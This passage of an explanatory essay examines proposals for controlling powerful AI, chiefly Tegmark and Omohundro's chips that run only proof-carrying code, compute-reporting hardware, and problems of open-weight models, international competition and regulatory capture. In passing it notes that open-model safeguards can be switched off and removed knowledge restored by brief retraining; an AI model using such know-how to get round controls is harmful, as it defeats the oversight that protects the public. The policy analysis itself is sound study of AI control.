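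Restraining the models themselves has become harder as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have improved. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Users can easily switch off their external safeguards and retrain them for another purpose. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge permanently, but outside testers can restore it with at most several hundred steps of retraining. Even if a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

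### Chips that refuse to run unproven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that hardware could enforce safety standards. Society would agree on the standards, and developers would attach a proof of compliance to their code. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make chips that check the proof and run only code that has one. The paper compares this with the approval of new drugs, except that the chips would enforce the decision automatically. A malicious user who downloaded an open-weight model would be unable to run it without a proof.

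They call the general device a *provable contract*, meaning secure hardware that checks whether an action follows a formal rule before allowing it. Provable contracts could also govern drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines. Unlike a company, which can break an ordinary contract and may then have to go to court, a machine under a provable contract would be physically unable to break it.

However, the chip requires a proof about the program it runs, and nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model. A chip that enforced the rule today would block all such models. It would enforce Russell's prohibition better than fines would, but it would not make any general-purpose system certifiable.

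Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this consequence. They expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. AI would discover useful methods by training networks, then translate what the networks had learned into ordinary code that a verifier could check. They admit that a system may need roughly human-level intelligence to explain its own knowledge in code, by which time it might be too late. They propose instead that a second AI examine the first one's network, and they hope rapid progress in this research will continue.

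Researchers are now developing hardware for a more modest purpose. Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors describe chips that could give trustworthy evidence of who is running what, where and at what scale. That evidence would help to enforce a licence, or the resource controls that Cohen and his co-authors want in their *Science* article. Engineers still have to make these mechanisms efficient and build them into existing data centres.

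Omohundro is less confident about controlling every chip in his later essay, *Regulating AGI*. He concedes that governments will struggle to regulate small models, which run on consumer hardware. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times. He therefore puts more weight on controlling what AI systems do than where they run. Cloud companies, social media sites and drone makers could refuse any AI that lacked a reliable record of its origin, and provable contracts could guard the most dangerous machines.

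This seems more practical and is close to the fourth reply. It would still miss someone who reads instructions on a home computer and follows them by hand. Omohundro also acknowledges that nobody can police all the models and content on the open internet.

The secure hardware could introduce its own risk. A chip might protect its secret keys by erasing them when it detects tampering, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an attacker could exploit this to disable the device. That may be an acceptable way for a weapon to fail, but the designers of a grid controller would have to show that the grid stayed safe when the controller's chips shut themselves down.

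### Rival countries and established companies

A country that forbids uncertified systems may lose business and influence to one that doesn't. *Provably Safe AI* calls a pause in AI development unstable for this reason, since China or another country could speed up while the United States waited. One commenter replied that even an unstable pause helps, because it gives people more time and leaves fewer of them working on dangerous systems. Omohundro had signed an open letter calling for a pause, but he thought the extra time would have lasting value only if people used it to build the tools for provable safety.

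This objection is stronger against some of the four replies than others. If one country imposed a ban, its residents could still download foreign open-weight models at most about a year behind the best. A country would probably postpone a future deadline if its foreign competitors had none. But a country that fitted verified controls to its own grid and water supply would be harder to attack, whatever its rivals did. DNA synthesis falls in between, because a virus made in a country without gatekeepers can still cross the border.

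Hardware that reports how much computing each side is doing could make an agreement between rivals easier to check, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors consider it a matter of mutual interest. Someone would still have to act on the reports. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, said at the same press briefing as Russell that enforcement would eventually require an independent global institution "with teeth".

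Within a country, established companies might use a strict rule to their advantage. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that technical work on safety will be useless if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. Capture could also be less obvious. A ban that exempts systems already on sale would protect their makers from new competitors. If a world model and specification cost £20 million, a company with annual revenue of £20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a company with annual revenue of £20 million would spend all of it. If chips run only approved code, whoever decides which proofs the chips accept will also decide who can offer AI.

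Tegmark and Omohundro propose formal rules, including voting procedures, for changing what the hardware enforces. These rules would make the process visible, but somebody would still have to choose the voters. The cost problem has a simpler remedy in narrow domains. For example, a government can pay for one world model of the national grid and let every company use it to prove that its controller is safe.
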